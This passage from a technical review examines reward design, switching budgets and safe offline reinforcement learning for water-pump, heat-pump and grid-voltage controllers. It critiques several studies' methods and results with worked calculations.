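The designers presumably intended a better result. Without discounting, the total running-time penalty over a day depends only on how long each pump runs, not on the order of the runs. Four equal, unbroken runs would then score best, which is close to the operators' routine of using each pump once. But the controller discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per minute, so the benefit of a low penalty now outweighs the harm of a higher one two hours later. This favours early swaps to fresher pumps. Donâncio and colleagues don't assume that their rewards lead to the best policy, and they describe writing such rewards by hand as a considerable engineering burden.

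This calculation only applies the formula, and a trained policy also responds to the tank penalties, but it is still worth doing before any training run. A designer can list a few good and bad days of operation, add up the reward for each, and check that the totals rank the days correctly.

### A fixed charge per start in a heat pump

A constant charge avoids the fading. Ahmed and colleagues derive theirs from the price of the equipment. A replacement compressor costs about €2,000 and the manufacturer rates it for about 150,000 starts, so each start costs €0.0133. A surcharge applies when two starts come less than an hour apart. The reward subtracts this wear charge, the electricity cost in euros, and the discomfort in kelvin-hours, each with a weight of 1. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour.

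Ahmed and colleagues trained controllers for a heat pump in BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. Every 15 minutes, the controller chooses a compressor capacity between 0 (off) and 1 (full). They trained two learning methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the same reward for five million steps each, equivalent to 143 years of operation. SAC adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random and reuses old data. PPO changes its policy in small steps and learns only from data collected by the latest policy. They trained both in a fast approximate model of the building and tested them in the full BOPTEST simulation.

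| 14-day test period | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Reported cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak heating | Built-in | 1.07 | 8.38 | 0.909 |
| | SAC | 0 | 0.78 | 1.013 |
| | PPO | 4.29 | 6.88 | 0.631 |
| Typical heating | Built-in | 1.50 | 9.45 | 0.413 |
| | SAC | 0 | 6.32 | 0.631 |
| | PPO | 2.64 | 9.09 | 0.255 |

SAC reached zero starts by never turning the compressor off and varying its capacity continuously, as an inverter-driven heat pump does. PPO left the compressor fully off for 61% of the peak period and 82% of the typical one, ran it at full capacity in between, and started it more often than the built-in controller. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to SAC's randomness bonus, which favours intermediate settings over extremes. They did not test this explanation separately, and they report only one set of results per method, so chance differences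 between training runs may have contributed.

The 11.5% cost increase that the abstract reports for SAC's gain in comfort is from the peak period. In the typical period, cost rose by 53% and comfort improved much less.

SAC's count of zero starts also depends on a generous definition of "on", which includes any command above 0.001 of full capacity. In the typical period, SAC's commands went as low as that and averaged 0.098. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real inverter needs at least 10% to 20% of capacity to run stably. A real compressor would therefore have had to either deliver more heat than SAC commanded or switch off and later restart. For the built-in controller, the compressor instead counted as on only when it drew more than 50 watts.

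The wear charge for one start equals the penalty for a room being one degree too cold for 48 seconds, which is a very weak deterrent. The study includes no run without the charge, so it can't show how much the charge influenced either policy, or whether SAC would have behaved differently without it. At PPO's 4.29 starts a day, a compressor would take 96 years to use up the 150,000 starts the study gives as its rated lifetime. Either the rating leaves out most of the damage that starts do, or this heat pump didn't need protection from cycling.

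The units matter more than anything else in this reward. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that SAC saved €0.20 of wear by avoiding 15 starts in the peak period, about twice the €0.10 it added in electricity costs. But they report that the built-in controller used 3.5 kWh over 14 days, an average of 10 watts, which is too little to heat a house. The energy figures are probably per square metre of floor. For a house of 100 square metres, the additional electricity would then cost about €10, fifty times the saving in wear.

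The same uncertainty affects the comparison of the two methods. If the peak figures are taken at face value, the three penalties add up to 1.8 for SAC and 8.3 for PPO, which means PPO failed to find the better policy even though the reward was sound. If the reward instead used the electricity cost of a whole 100-square-metre house, the totals would be about 102 for SAC and 71 for PPO, and PPO's policy would score better despite its cold rooms and frequent starts. A designer who sees a controller cycling needs to know whether the algorithm missed the better policy or the reward favoured cycling, because changing the reward fixes only the second problem.

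Worms has no equivalent of SAC's solution because its pumps run at one speed. Keeping a pump on all day avoids starts only until the tank fills.

### How voltage controllers price tap changes and capacitor switching

Power-grid researchers have penalized switching for longer, and their weights show that the same number can mean different things on different plants. The default reward in the test problem by Gao and Yu subtracts 0.1 for every position a tap changer moves and every capacitor that changes state. It also subtracts 0.5 times the sum of voltage deviations from nominal and 1.0 times the power lost in the lines.

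If one tap step brings every load 0.625% closer to nominal, it raises the reward by 0.003 points per load in each half-hour. On the small test grid with 9 loads, the step has to remain useful for two hours to offset its switching penalty of 0.1 points. On the medium grid with 85 loads, it offsets the penalty within the first half-hour. The same penalty therefore allows far more tap movement on the larger grid, although each step wears the mechanism just as much. A designer who moves a reward from one plant to another has to set the switching penalty again.

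Gao and Yu also offer a version that applies a penalty of 0.5 for each load whose voltage is more than 5% from nominal and no penalty for smaller deviations. This removes the incentive to use tap movements for small corrections that no customer would notice.

*PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) provides a similar test environment with hourly decisions. In its example settings, a tap step and a capacitor operation each carry a penalty of 1/33, or about 0.03. The penalty for a voltage violation is proportional to its size, so a node 1% outside the permitted band for an hour adds 0.01. Moving the tap changer by one position is therefore penalized about as much as leaving three nodes 1% out of band for an hour. These weights would discourage frequent switching, including some of the switching that keeps voltages within the band.

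In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) use the PowerGym environment and keep a fixed penalty for capacitor switching in the reward, but handle the voltage limits through a separate penalty whose weight adapts during training. They argue that a small fixed weight on voltage lets violations persist, while a large one makes the controller overly cautious and restricts its exploration. In simulations of a 13-node grid, their method produced less severe violations and lower power losses than the methods they compared it with. It also corrects unsafe actions during training with a program that imitates an operator, so the improvement can't be credited to the adaptive weight alone.

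The division makes sense when wear only costs money, because a price lets the learner weigh one more capacitor operation against the energy it saves. A price works less well when the rule is a fixed limit on the number of operations. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration*, quote grid codes that cap the number of tap-changer adjustments per day. They argue that a reinforcement learner needs penalties or blocked actions to respect such a rule, and that both make training less efficient. They instead use a language model to schedule the tap changers and capacitors a day ahead from hourly forecasts. The learner adjusts only the solar inverters, which have no contacts to wear out.

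Conventional optimisation can enforce a daily switching limit directly. *Neural Two-Stage Stochastic Volt-VAR Optimization for Three-Phase Unbalanced Distribution Systems* (2025) sets a maximum number of tap changes for each transformer in the day's plan. The optimiser rejects any plan that exceeds this maximum, however much the plan would save. This approach requires a model of the grid and a forecast for the day, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

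### Letting a budget set the price

Owners usually find it easier to say "four switches a day" than to say what a switch is worth in kelvin-hours or litres. A *Lagrange multiplier* converts the first kind of statement into the second. It is a price per unit of cost, and the learning process adjusts it until the budget holds. The learner maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi) - d\big]$$

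where *J_r* is the expected total reward, *J_c* the expected total cost, *d* the budget and λ the multiplier. For a given λ, this is an ordinary learning problem in which every switch costs λ points. After each round of training, the multiplier changes according to the result:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big\}$$

The hat marks the observed switching, averaged over the days in the round, and η is the step size. The multiplier rises when this average is above the budget and falls when it is below, but never drops below zero. For example, the budget might be 4 switches a day, with a step size of 0.05 and a multiplier that starts at 0.

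| Round | Observed switches per day | Difference from budget | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9 | +5 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.65 |

The multiplier keeps rising in round 3, even though switching has fallen by more than half, because it depends on the accumulated excess over the switching limit, not on the trend. At the end, that excess is 8 + 5 + 1 − 1 = 13, and 13 times the step size is 0.65.

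This accumulation makes the method sensitive to its step size. With η at 0.5, the first round would set the penalty at 4 points per switch, and the controller might stop switching until several rounds under budget lowered it again. A very small step leaves the penalty too low for most of the training. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, describe multiplier updates as unstable in practice, because the multiplier reacts to a balance between reward and constraint that keeps shifting as the policy learns. Akter and Nazaripouya add an adjustment based on the trend in violations to dampen such swings.

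A multiplier that keeps rising is a useful warning that two limits may contradict each other. Suppose the tank needs at least four switches a day to stay within its limits, but the owner sets a budget of two. The switching multiplier then rises by at least 0.1 per round for as long as the controller keeps the tank within its limits. If the tank limit also has a multiplier, that multiplier rises too once the controller starts saving switches by letting the tank go outside its limits. No setting of the learning method can fix this. If the tank limit is only a fixed penalty, the growing penalty on switching eventually outweighs it, and the controller lets the tank run low.

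Results from simulated grids suggest that adjusting the penalty during training can work much better than fixing it in advance. *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (Chen, 2024) compared the two approaches on grids with 33 and 69 nodes. The controller reduced power losses while keeping the voltage within 5% of nominal. It was trained on 200 days of real load data at 15-minute intervals and tested on another 10 days. The augmented Lagrangian method, AL-SAC, adds a multiplier and a term based on the squared distance from the budget to SAC. Ordinary SAC used a fixed penalty of either 0.5 or 5. An optimiser with an exact model of the grid provided a reference.

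| Method | Loss, 33 nodes (MW) | Voltage violation, 33 nodes | Loss, 69 nodes (MW) | Voltage violation, 69 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 0.5 | 0.0661 | 0.0174 | 0.1480 | 0.0226 |
| SAC, penalty 5 | 0.0802 | 0.0033 | 0.1219 | 0.0098 |
| AL-SAC | 0.0426 | 0.0003 | 0.0501 | 0.0004 |
| Optimiser with exact model | 0.0439 | 0 | 0.0343 | 0 |

On the 33-node grid, raising the fixed penalty tenfold reduced violations by 81% but increased losses by 21%. AL-SAC did better on both measures. It lost slightly less power than the supposedly optimal reference, perhaps because AL-SAC didn't always stay within the voltage limits. On the 69-node grid, its losses were 46% above the reference, so the paper's claim of near-optimal results holds only for the 33-node grid.

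The comparison is also weak because it tests only two fixed penalties. Once a multiplier settles, it acts as a fixed penalty, so a third or fourth value might have come closer to its results. On the larger grid, SAC with the smaller penalty did worse on both losses and violations, which looks like a training failure rather than a trade-off. The main gap for a pump station is that Chen's controller has no equipment switching to limit. It adjusts only inverters and electronic compensators, and its multiplier limits voltage violations.

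*Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) applies a multiplier to a switching budget, which lets the controller open up to five high-voltage lines. Each type of constraint has its own multiplier, which rises while violations persist and decays once they stop. The method first scales each violation by its typical range, because an overloaded line and an unbalanced grid are measured in different units. After training, the multipliers stay fixed. The budget is also an input to the policy, so a single network covers all six values from zero to five. A similar input at Worms would let the utility tighten its switching budget during a heatwave without training a new controller. However, the budget in this paper limits how many lines the controller opens, not how often a device may switch in a day.

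### The budget as an average, and the days before it holds

As with any CMDP budget, the multiplier limits only the average. If some policy can meet the budget and training converges to a solution, the pumps will average at most 4 switches a day. Nine days with no switches and one day with 40 would meet that limit, even if those 40 included 20 starts of the same motor.

The exact solution can use different numbers of switches on different days. Suppose the budget averages four switches a day, and the best schedule uses six when the multiplier is just below 0.7 and two when it is just above. No multiplier value makes four switches the best choice, so the multiplier moves back and forth across 0.7. The policy that meets the budget exactly uses the six-switch schedule on half of all days and the two-switch schedule on the rest. This may be acceptable for wear that builds up over years, but not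 for motor heating, which has to be limited with a timer or an hourly count.

Hao and colleagues raise a related objection to state limits. An expected total measures safety only in aggregate, so it doesn't show whether the current action makes a later violation more likely. The signal also becomes sparser as the controller improves. If the Worms tank drops below 3 m once a year, the learner gets one informative event in 525,600 minutes.

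The guarantee also does not cover training. In the four rounds above, the pumps averaged 7.25 switches a day, almost twice the budget, and the wear from those days is permanent. Sootla and colleagues think a learner without a model of the plant will almost certainly visit unsafe regions before it learns to avoid them, so the realistic aim is fewer violations.

They suggest a schedule that starts training with a strict budget and relaxes it towards the real one, because their experiments usually showed smaller bursts of cost when the budget was lower. One version uses a simple feedback rule that loosens the budget when recent costs are well below it and tightens it when they are above. Another learns when to change the budget. At Worms, training could start at four switches a day and end at eight, but it could not start at zero, because the controller must be able to do its task at every budget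 in the schedule. In their experiments on a simulated pendulum and simulated robots, the schedules could reduce violations during training but did not eliminate them.

Sootla and colleagues also distinguish a limit on the average from one that must hold with probability one. A daily ceiling is of the second kind. Enforcing it depends much more heavily on the remaining-budget variable, because a policy that must never exceed eight switches needs the number remaining as an input at every minute.

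### Learning when to act

A controller with a budget of eight switches a day acts in at most eight of the day's 1,440 minutes. Standard methods still compare all the actions every minute, and they have to learn separately in each state that doing nothing is best.

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, split the decision in two. Their method, LICRA, has one policy that proposes an action and another that decides whether to carry it out. The second policy works like a gate. It opens only when the proposed action is worth more than its cost:

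$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\ \underbrace{R(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s'_a)}_{\text{act}},\ \ \underbrace{R(s,0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s'_0)}_{\text{do nothing}}\ \Big\}$$

Here *a* is the proposed action, *c* its cost, and *s′* the state that follows. Suppose keeping NP2 running has a value of 50.0 and changing to NP3 has a value of 50.8 before the cost of switching. At the multiplier of 0.65 from the example above, the two switches have a total cost of 1.30. This reduces the value of changing to 49.5, which is less than 50.0, so the gate stays closed. At a pump station, "do nothing" must mean "keep the present setting", because if it meant "all pumps off", the controller would stop a pump each time the gate stayed closed.

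To cap the number of actions, LICRA again uses the remaining-budget variable, *z*, which starts at the maximum and falls by one each time the gate opens. If *z* drops below zero, a large negative number replaces the reward. Mguni and colleagues prove that the Q-learning version converges under standard assumptions and that the best policy depends on both the ordinary state and *z*. With a large enough penalty, that policy stays within the limit every time, not just on average. A learner still has to discover the penalty, most directly by exceeding the limit.

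LICRA's variable *z* counts actions, but for a pump station it would have to count switches. Replacing NP2 with NP3 is one action, but it should reduce *z* by two because it switches one pump off and another on.

The tests use one financial problem and two simulated vehicles. Each action carries a penalty, and higher scores are better. Each average covers 20 training runs for the portfolio, 5 for driving and 6 for the lander. LICRA trains its acting policy with PPO in every test and its gate with either PPO or SAC.

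| Task | Cost of acting | LICRA (gate's learning method) | Standard method, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between two assets | 1 per transfer | 26.40 (PPO) | 19.60 (PPO) |
| Driving on a motorway | Fixed cost plus the square of the acceleration | 2.63 (PPO) | 0.24 (PPO) |
| Driving on a motorway | Same | 1.75 (SAC) | 0.37 (SAC) |
| Landing a spacecraft | Fixed cost per action | 98.03 (SAC) | 61.20 (SAC) |
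| Landing a spacecraft | Same | 58.84 (PPO) | 49.77 (PPO) |

When PPO was used throughout, the gate raised the score in all three tasks, by the largest factor in driving. The comparisons with plain SAC don't isolate the gate's effect, because the acting policy was also trained by a different method. Mguni and colleagues suggest that the ordinary methods rarely choose an acceleration of exactly zero and so incur the fixed cost at almost every step. That problem is specific to continuous actions. The Worms controller has five discrete actions and already receives the previous one as part of its state, so the gate would probably help it less. The tasks also put a cost on acting but don't cap the number of actions.

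The gate alone does not make exploration gentle on the equipment either, because it has to learn when to open. An untrained gate that opens at random half the time would let through 720 proposals a day. If each accepted proposal replaces one pump with another, it uses two switches, so a daily budget of eight allows the gate to open four times, or once every 360 minutes. On real pumps, the gate would therefore have to open only rarely from the start of training.

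## Starting from the operators' records

The operators at Worms already switch rarely and keep the tank within its limits. Their three years of records contain about 1.6 million decisions. Copying those decisions adds no wear, so such records are usually the first place to look for a safe policy.

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner learns from records of past operation, with no new trials on the plant. Each recorded minute supplies a state, an action and the state that followed. The designer can calculate the reward afterwards, so the same records can train controllers for different rewards.

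### Why Q-values go wrong without new trials

The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate among all five actions in the next state. In many states, however, the operators took only one or two of those actions, so the network has to estimate the values of the others from different states. Some of these estimates will be too high, and taking the maximum favours them.

Suppose all five actions in some state are truly worth 50 points. The records cover NP2 well, so its estimate is right, but the other four estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the five estimates will average about 55. The update passes 99% of this excess back to the minute before, where it can add to a new excess. Even an excess of 0.1 points a minute, repeated over a long series of such states, builds up to about 10 points.

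A controller connected to the plant would correct an overestimate by trying the action and receiving less reward than predicted. An offline learner can't do this, so its policy tends to prefer actions that the records cover poorly. Donâncio and Vercouter identify this overestimation as the problem with ordinary Q-learning on a fixed set of records.

Pump records contain especially few examples of switching. If the operators change the action at most eight times a day, at least 99.4% of recorded minutes continue the previous action. A year of records then contains more than half a million examples of continuing, but at most about 2,900 of starting, stopping or replacing a pump.

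### Restricting the actions or averaging the estimates

One remedy is to stop the learner from choosing actions that the operators did not take. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) first trains a model *G* that predicts how likely the operators were to take each action in a given state. The controller then picks the action with the highest Q-value, but only from those that are likely enough:

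$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'} G(a'\mid s)} > 0.3$$

The threshold used at Worms is 0.3. If the model gives NP2 a probability of 60%, "all off" 25% and NP3 10%, an action needs more than 18% (0.3 × 60%) to qualify. The controller can then choose only NP2 or "all off", even if NP3 has the highest Q-value. The same restriction applies during the update, so overrated actions don't distort the other estimates.

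On a plant that rarely switches, this rule could block too many switches. When NP2 is running, the rule allows stopping it only in states where the operators stopped it in more than 23% of the recorded minutes. Operators don't time their stops that consistently, so with a perfectly accurate model of their behavior, the rule would hardly ever allow a switch. This is an inference from the formula. The BCQ policies at Worms did use several pumps, so their model must have been less accurate.

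Random Ensemble Mixture (REM) leaves all actions available and makes the estimates less erratic. The Worms version trains five Q-networks. For each small batch of data it draws five random weights that add up to 1, and trains the weighted average:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \alpha_k\, Q_k(s,a), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{5}\alpha_k = 1$$

If the five networks value an action at 46, 49, 50, 51 and 64, their equally weighted average is 52, so one network's error no longer decides the choice. The average is still wrong if all five networks make the same error, which can happen because they are trained on the same records. REM also relies on a large and diverse set of records. Operators who follow a fixed routine for years produce a large set that may lack diversity.

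### How SIMIL copies the operators

Donâncio and Vercouter combine REM with a method of their own, Safety through Intrinsically Motivated Imitation Learning (SIMIL). It collects new data in the simulator as follows:

1. Describe the present state by four numbers: tank level, water consumption, time of day and month.
2. Find the *k* most similar states in the operators' records, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences. The search skips some recorded minutes to save computing time.
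3. Take the action that the operators chose most often in those *k* states, and apply it in the simulator for one minute.
4. Add a bonus to the reward that depends on how densely the records cover the present state.
5. Store the state, the action, the increased reward and the next state.

The Q-networks then train on the stored transitions. The bonus is a weight ρ multiplied by an estimate of density:

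$$\eta(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{s - s_i}{h}\right)$$

Here the *s_i* are the recorded states, *K* is a bell-shaped curve, and *h* sets its width. Each recorded state close to *s* adds to the total, so the bonus is high for ordinary conditions and low for unusual ones, the reverse of a novelty bonus.

SIMIL isn't strictly offline, because it needs a simulator or a plant to act on. It doesn't explore in the usual sense either, because every action during data collection comes from the operators' records. It adds information about the results of those actions in states that the operators did not reach in quite the same way. After training, the network chooses actions without searching the records, so safety in service depends entirely on what the network has learned.

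Donâncio and Vercouter scale the network's inputs to between 0 and 1. If the search measures distance using the same scaled values, 23:59 and midnight are as far apart as two times of day can be, and so are December and January among the months. Near midnight, the search would mostly find records from one side of it. Encoding hours and months as points on a circle avoids this.

### What the policies did with a year of demand

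Donâncio and Vercouter used one year of records for learning and another for evaluation. They trained five models with each method on each of two rewards. One reward favours pumps that move more water per kilowatt, and the other penalizes electricity use directly. They ran all evaluations in the simulator. The table shows average electricity use compared with real operation, with the standard deviation.

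| Method | Efficiency reward | Electricity reward |
|---|---|---|
| SIMIL + REM | −4.05% ± 1.97 | −3.33% ± 5.77 |
| BCQ | −3.54% ± 2.71 | −1.40% ± 3.33 |
| REM | −1.11% ± 9.78 | +4.08% ± 7.93 |

SIMIL has the best average in both columns, but five models are too few to show that it is better than BCQ. It leads BCQ by 0.5 percentage points under the efficiency reward and 1.9 points under the electricity reward, with standard errors of 1.5 and 3.0 if the deviations describe the spread across the five models. SIMIL's clearest benefit is consistency under the efficiency reward. A typical REM policy could use between 11% less and 9% more electricity than the operators, whereas SIMIL's policies stayed within a few points of each other.

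A 4% saving could also come from keeping less water in reserve. Ignoring friction, running the tank 2 m lower all year reduces the pumping height, and therefore the electricity used, by almost 4%, but it also reduces the stored water by 3,200 cubic metres. Donâncio and Vercouter observe that policies trained on the electricity reward tend to keep tank levels low because pumping to a lower level uses less electricity, so an owner should compare electricity use at equal average tank levels.

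The policies also divided time among the actions differently than the operators did. The next table shows the share of time the best policy of each kind spent on each action. The last column gives the smallest share of the operators' time that would have to move to a different action to match the policy's division.

| Policy | Off | NP1 | NP2 | NP3 | NP4 | Time moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
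| Operators | 30.47% | 8.30% | 43.42% | 8.31% | 9.50% | – |
| SIMIL + REM, efficiency | 17.05% | 0.17% | 28.54% | 5.29% | 48.95% | 39% |
| BCQ, efficiency | 22.87% | 17.79% | 8.13% | 51.09% | 0.12% | 52% |
| REM, efficiency | 11.38% | 4.93% | 0.87% | 82.82% | 0% | 75% |
| SIMIL + REM, electricity | 28.08% | 3.12% | 36.04% | 4.89% | 27.87% | 18% |
| BCQ, electricity | 37.11% | 37.48% | 0.06% | 25.35% | 0% | 53% |
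| REM, electricity | 32.64% | 25.85% | 0.04% | 41.47% | 0% | 53% |

SIMIL stays closest to the operators under both rewards, but even its efficiency policy runs the smallest pump for almost 12 hours a day instead of 2 hours and 17 minutes. BCQ restricts each decision to what operators plausibly did, but small permitted departures can add up to a very different schedule. Over a year, its efficiency policy ran NP3 six times as much as the operators did.

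The shift between pumps also makes the savings less certain, because the simulator leaves out pump efficiency. If NP4 is several per cent less efficient than NP2, moving the work to it could cancel a 4% saving on the real meter.

Donâncio and Vercouter tested bonus weights of 0, 1 and 5. A weight of 1 gave a higher average reward than no bonus under both reward functions. Raising it to 5 helped slightly under the efficiency reward but reduced the average under the electricity reward, because the records are densest at middle tank levels and that reward favours low ones. They compared total reward, not the number of limit violations, so the test doesn't show whether a stronger bonus makes the policy safer.

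### Whether copying makes the policy safe

Donâncio and Vercouter conclude that their rewards lead to policies that satisfy the safety constraints and protect the equipment, but their evidence is incomplete. They report that the policies generally kept the tank within its safe range, but attribute the low points in reward mainly to missed tank limits. They don't report how many minutes the tank spent outside its limits or the lowest level it reached.

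They don't count switches either. The efficiency policy trained with SIMIL used NP1 for 0.17% of the time, or about 15 hours in a year. That could be a few long runs on hot days or about 900 one-minute runs. Both would use similar amounts of electricity, but the 900 starts would wear the motor more.

The similarity search could itself cause switching, because it ignores which pump is running now. At a level of 7 m, the operators had NP2 on during some afternoons and everything off during others. A search that uses only the level, consumption, time and month can return both kinds of record. Donâncio and Vercouter publish neither *k* nor any switch counts, so the following figures are an inference. If *k* were 5, 90% of similar records showed NP2 on, and the neighbours were drawn afresh every minute, the majority would be "off" about once in 117 minutes. Counting each change to "off" and back,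 the action would change 24 times a day, three times the operators' maximum number of switches. Successive minutes share many neighbours, so the real number should be lower in this case, but it would be higher where the records are more evenly divided.

Adding the running pump to the search would not fully solve the problem. In over 99% of recorded minutes, the operators continued the previous action, so the most common action among the neighbours would almost always be to continue it. The copy would then keep a pump running well after an operator would have stopped it.

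The density bonus has a different weakness, which is that how common a condition is can be an imperfect guide to how safe it is. Density changes smoothly with tank level, so unless the curve *K* is only a few centimetres wide, the bonus at 2.95 m is almost the same as at 3.05 m, although only one of these levels is permitted. A hot day with very high consumption earns a low bonus because it is rare, even if the controller handles it perfectly.

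Emergencies leave few records. A six-hour burst main accounts for 360 minutes, or 0.07% of a year, and the nearest neighbours to those minutes may come from ordinary busy days when a different response was right. The records may also lack a usable action for the hours of highest demand, when the operators run two pumps at once. The five shares in the evaluation year add up to 100%, so either the operators never ran two pumps at once that year or the researchers left those minutes out.

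### Small departures from a safe baseline

A controller that only copies the operators can't do much better than they do. García and Fernández designed Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL) to go slightly beyond a baseline that is safe but not optimal. The baseline must be a working controller that can supply an action at any moment, so the operators' records alone are not enough.

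PI-SRL first builds a memory of cases, each pairing a state with the action the baseline took there. If a new state lies within a distance θ of a stored case, it counts as *known*, and the learner copies the action from the nearest case. Otherwise the baseline acts, and the state and action become a new case. In a simulated car-parking task, the learner relied almost entirely on its own cases after 40 to 50 attempts, and the two runs shown had no collisions at this stage.

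The baseline's help in unknown states was essential. García and Fernández also tried storing everything the baseline did while hovering a simulated helicopter. After 100 flights they had 600,000 cases, but a controller that copied the nearest one still crashed continuously. Each small mismatch moves the helicopter slightly off the recorded path, so the next match is worse. A year of minute-by-minute data from Worms contains a similar number of cases (525,600). Copying should work better for a large tank, which drifts far more slowly than a helicopter, but the number of records alone is not enough to establish that.

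The learner then explores by adding random noise to the copied actions. The size of the noise, σ, controls the risk. García and Fernández start at 0.0000009 and increase it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great. If the noise carries the system into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the system returns to a known one. The learner updates its cases only from attempts whose total reward comes close to the best so far. It replaces a known action only when the new one did better than expected.

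García and Fernández describe the method as completely safe only while it copies the baseline, and they accept that exploration may lead to damage. The distance θ is also critical, because the method treats unfamiliar states as known if θ is too large.

A controller can add a small amount of noise to the timing of an on/off pump, though not to its on/off setting. If the operators usually start NP2 at 4:00, the controller could start it at 3:50 or 4:10. With a surplus of 800 cubic metres an hour, ten minutes changes the Worms tank level by about 8 cm, and the number of switches stays the same. Shifting the start time is a useful trial and much gentler than running another pump for one minute.

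### Handing over control gradually

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, also start from a working baseline, but remove it completely by the end of training. At every step, either the baseline or the learner chooses the action. The learner's action goes ahead if its estimated value beats the best value so far in that attempt by a set margin. Otherwise it goes ahead with probability

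$$p\,\lambda^{t}$$

where *t* is the number of steps since the attempt began. With λ below 1, this probability shrinks as the attempt goes on, which gives the baseline time to recover from the learner's mistakes. Both *p* and λ rise during training until they reach 1 and the learner makes every decision.

Bolychev and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a simulated robot, with ten training runs for each of two standard learning methods, TD3 and SAC. The trained vehicle learners reached the goal in over 99% of attempts and mostly avoided a contaminated area that the baseline drove through. The robot learners collected a valuable object in over 99% of attempts, compared with 17% for the baseline, but reached the final goal in only 94% (TD3) and 85% (SAC), while the baseline always reached it. Learners trained from scratch reached it in 32% and 11% of attempts.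 The gradual handover therefore helped a great deal, but the robot still became less reliable than the baseline in return for a higher reward.

The success rate also dipped slightly near the end of the handover, when the baseline could no longer correct mistakes. Bolychev and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the controller respects constraints. A plant owner would therefore need to keep some protection in place after the handover.

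Alternating between two controllers every minute would also be hard on pumps. With the vehicle's initial settings, *p* = 0.8 and λ = 0.995, random handovers would put the learner in control for about 160 of the day's 1,440 minutes. If it always chose a different pump from the baseline, this would cause about 190 action changes, or 380 switches. Epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 0.1 causes about the same number. At a pump station, it would be better to hand over control for whole pump runs or whole days.

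### Learning the limits from safe examples

Papadopoulos and Vouros propose SafeQIL for cases where nobody has written down the limits. It learns cautious behaviour from safe demonstrations without reconstructing those limits. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability φ(*s*) that a state belongs with the demonstrations. The learner gives most weight to the ordinary reward in familiar states and to a penalty of log φ(*s*) in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is −0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. SafeQIL also lowers the Q-value of an unfamiliar state towards that of a similar demonstrated state to counter overestimation.

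Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated driving tasks, then let the learner practise in simulation. They compared the learner with plain SAC, which ignores safety. The cost measures safety violations, so lower is better.

| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, SAC | Cost, human | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 34.2 | 49.2 | 0 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
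| Driving in a circle | 29.3 | 392.2 | 0 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 70.1 | 299.3 | 0 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 57.2 | 245.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% but never came close to the human demonstrators' cost of zero. The demonstrators also earned a higher reward in three of the four tasks. The discriminator has the same limitation as SIMIL's density bonus, because it detects only whether a state is familiar, which is indirect evidence that the state is safe. At Worms, the utility should therefore write the 3 m floor directly into the controller and use demonstrations only to learn how much switching is acceptable.

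### When records are enough, and when they are not

Candelieri, Ponti and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Optimal Control of Dynamic Systems*, directly test how much a controller can learn from safe records. They used a cautious controller's records to build statistical models that predict the cost and the next state, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The new controller chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost among those whose predicted result stays within the limits by a safety margin.

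The old controller refilled a simulated water tank as fast as it could, whatever the price of electricity, while the new one moved pumping to cheaper hours. Candelieri and colleagues tested the new controller on each of 365 days with models built from the other 364, using a margin of four standard deviations, and found no violations. When they ran it continuously for a year, it left the tank lower at the end of a day than at the start of any recorded day, and they had to widen the margin to five standard deviations to prevent violations. They could make this adjustment without risk because the tank was simulated, but someone running a real tank has to choose the margin before the first violation shows that it is too small.

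The results for house heating were worse. The new controller cut costs by about 2.5%, but it exceeded the start-up temperature limit on 14 of 60 days and left the permitted band on 35. The violations were small, typically 0.2 to 0.4 degrees, but they occurred despite a margin of six standard deviations, which should almost never fail if the model's uncertainty is right. Candelieri and colleagues explain that the model predicted poorly because saving money took the house into conditions that the records did not cover.

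Records are therefore most useful for comparing choices that the operators have varied. NP1 ran for 8.3% of the evaluation year at Worms, or about 44,000 minutes. At no more than one run a day, those minutes come from at most 365 separate runs. A learner can compare early starts with late ones if the runs began at many different hours and tank levels. But 44,000 minutes of runs that all began at 5 a.m. would contain no evidence about starting at 2 p.m.

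A designer can check this before the new policy reaches the plant. For every start and stop the policy makes in the simulator, the designer counts the recorded runs that began at a similar level, hour and demand, used the same pump and lasted about as long. A decision with few or no matches is a new trial, even if the controller never explores on purpose.

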